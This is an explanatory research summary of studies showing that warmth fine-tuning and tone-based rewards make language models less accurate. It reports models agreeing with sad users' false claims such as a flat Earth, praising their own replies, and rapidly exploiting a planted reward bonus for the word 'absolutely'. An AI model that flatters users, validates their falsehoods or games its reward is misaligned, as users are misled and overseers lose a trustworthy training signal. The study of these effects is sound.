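Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training models on warmer replies, an obvious solution if reasoning models seem cold, can make them less reliable. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

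The models made more mistakes on all four tests the researchers used.

| Test | Average increase in errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase, after accounting for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

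Forgetting caused by SFT doesn't explain this well. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on direct, unemotional "cold" rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

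*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the rewriting instructions, which suggest a possible cause. GPT-4o had to preserve every factual detail, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs, especially since it has learned from the writing of people, who often avoid contradicting someone who is upset.

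The cold rewrites suggest that training for a narrow target doesn't always change skills that the developer doesn't measure, at least not factual accuracy. RL on mathematics also left chat scores almost unchanged in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. The risk seems greatest when the target conflicts with the other skill, as reassuring someone conflicts with correcting them. Solving an equation creates no such conflict with being kind. Training can also favour replies that break a rule that the reward can't measure, as probably happened when chat training lowered IFEval scores.

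Wang and colleagues at Tencent checked that their empathetic model, trained with RLVER, could still do mathematics, write code and follow instructions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models passed similar checks and still agreed with sad users' mistakes. An empathetic model also needs to be tested with upset users who say something false. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they haven't tested either.

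### Rewards that flattery can satisfy

A reward for tone has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgement, and both can prefer the wrong responses. During RLVER's training, the model praised users more and more often, and the praise increasingly raised the simulated user's emotion score. Some of that praise may have been deserved, but the reward measures only how the simulated user feels, so true and false compliments can score equally well.

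Bhaskar and colleagues looked for similar habits in their first Llama model. The table shows how much each habit increased during RL on chat.

| Habit | Without thinking | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words per reply | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per reply | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Replies ending with an offer to continue (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
| Replies that praise themselves (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

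Both versions' replies became much longer, and some of the extra text may have been useful. Self-praise, such as calling a reply comprehensive, is harder to defend. The thinking version added fewer bullet points than the other version but praised its own replies more, so training it to think changed how it wrote to score well with the reward model but did not stop it from doing so.

The researchers added a bonus for any reply containing the word "absolutely" to test how quickly a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. After 70 updates, 96% of the thinking model's replies contained the word, compared with 19% of the other model's. By 100 updates, both were above 90%. If thinking helps a model exploit a reward sooner, a reasoning model needs a more carefully designed reward for tone than an ordinary chat model.

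Larger reward models may help. Nvidia tried sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones scored replies more on style than on overall quality. But the reward model with the best score on a standard test didn't always produce the best chatbot, so developers still have to read what the trained model writes.
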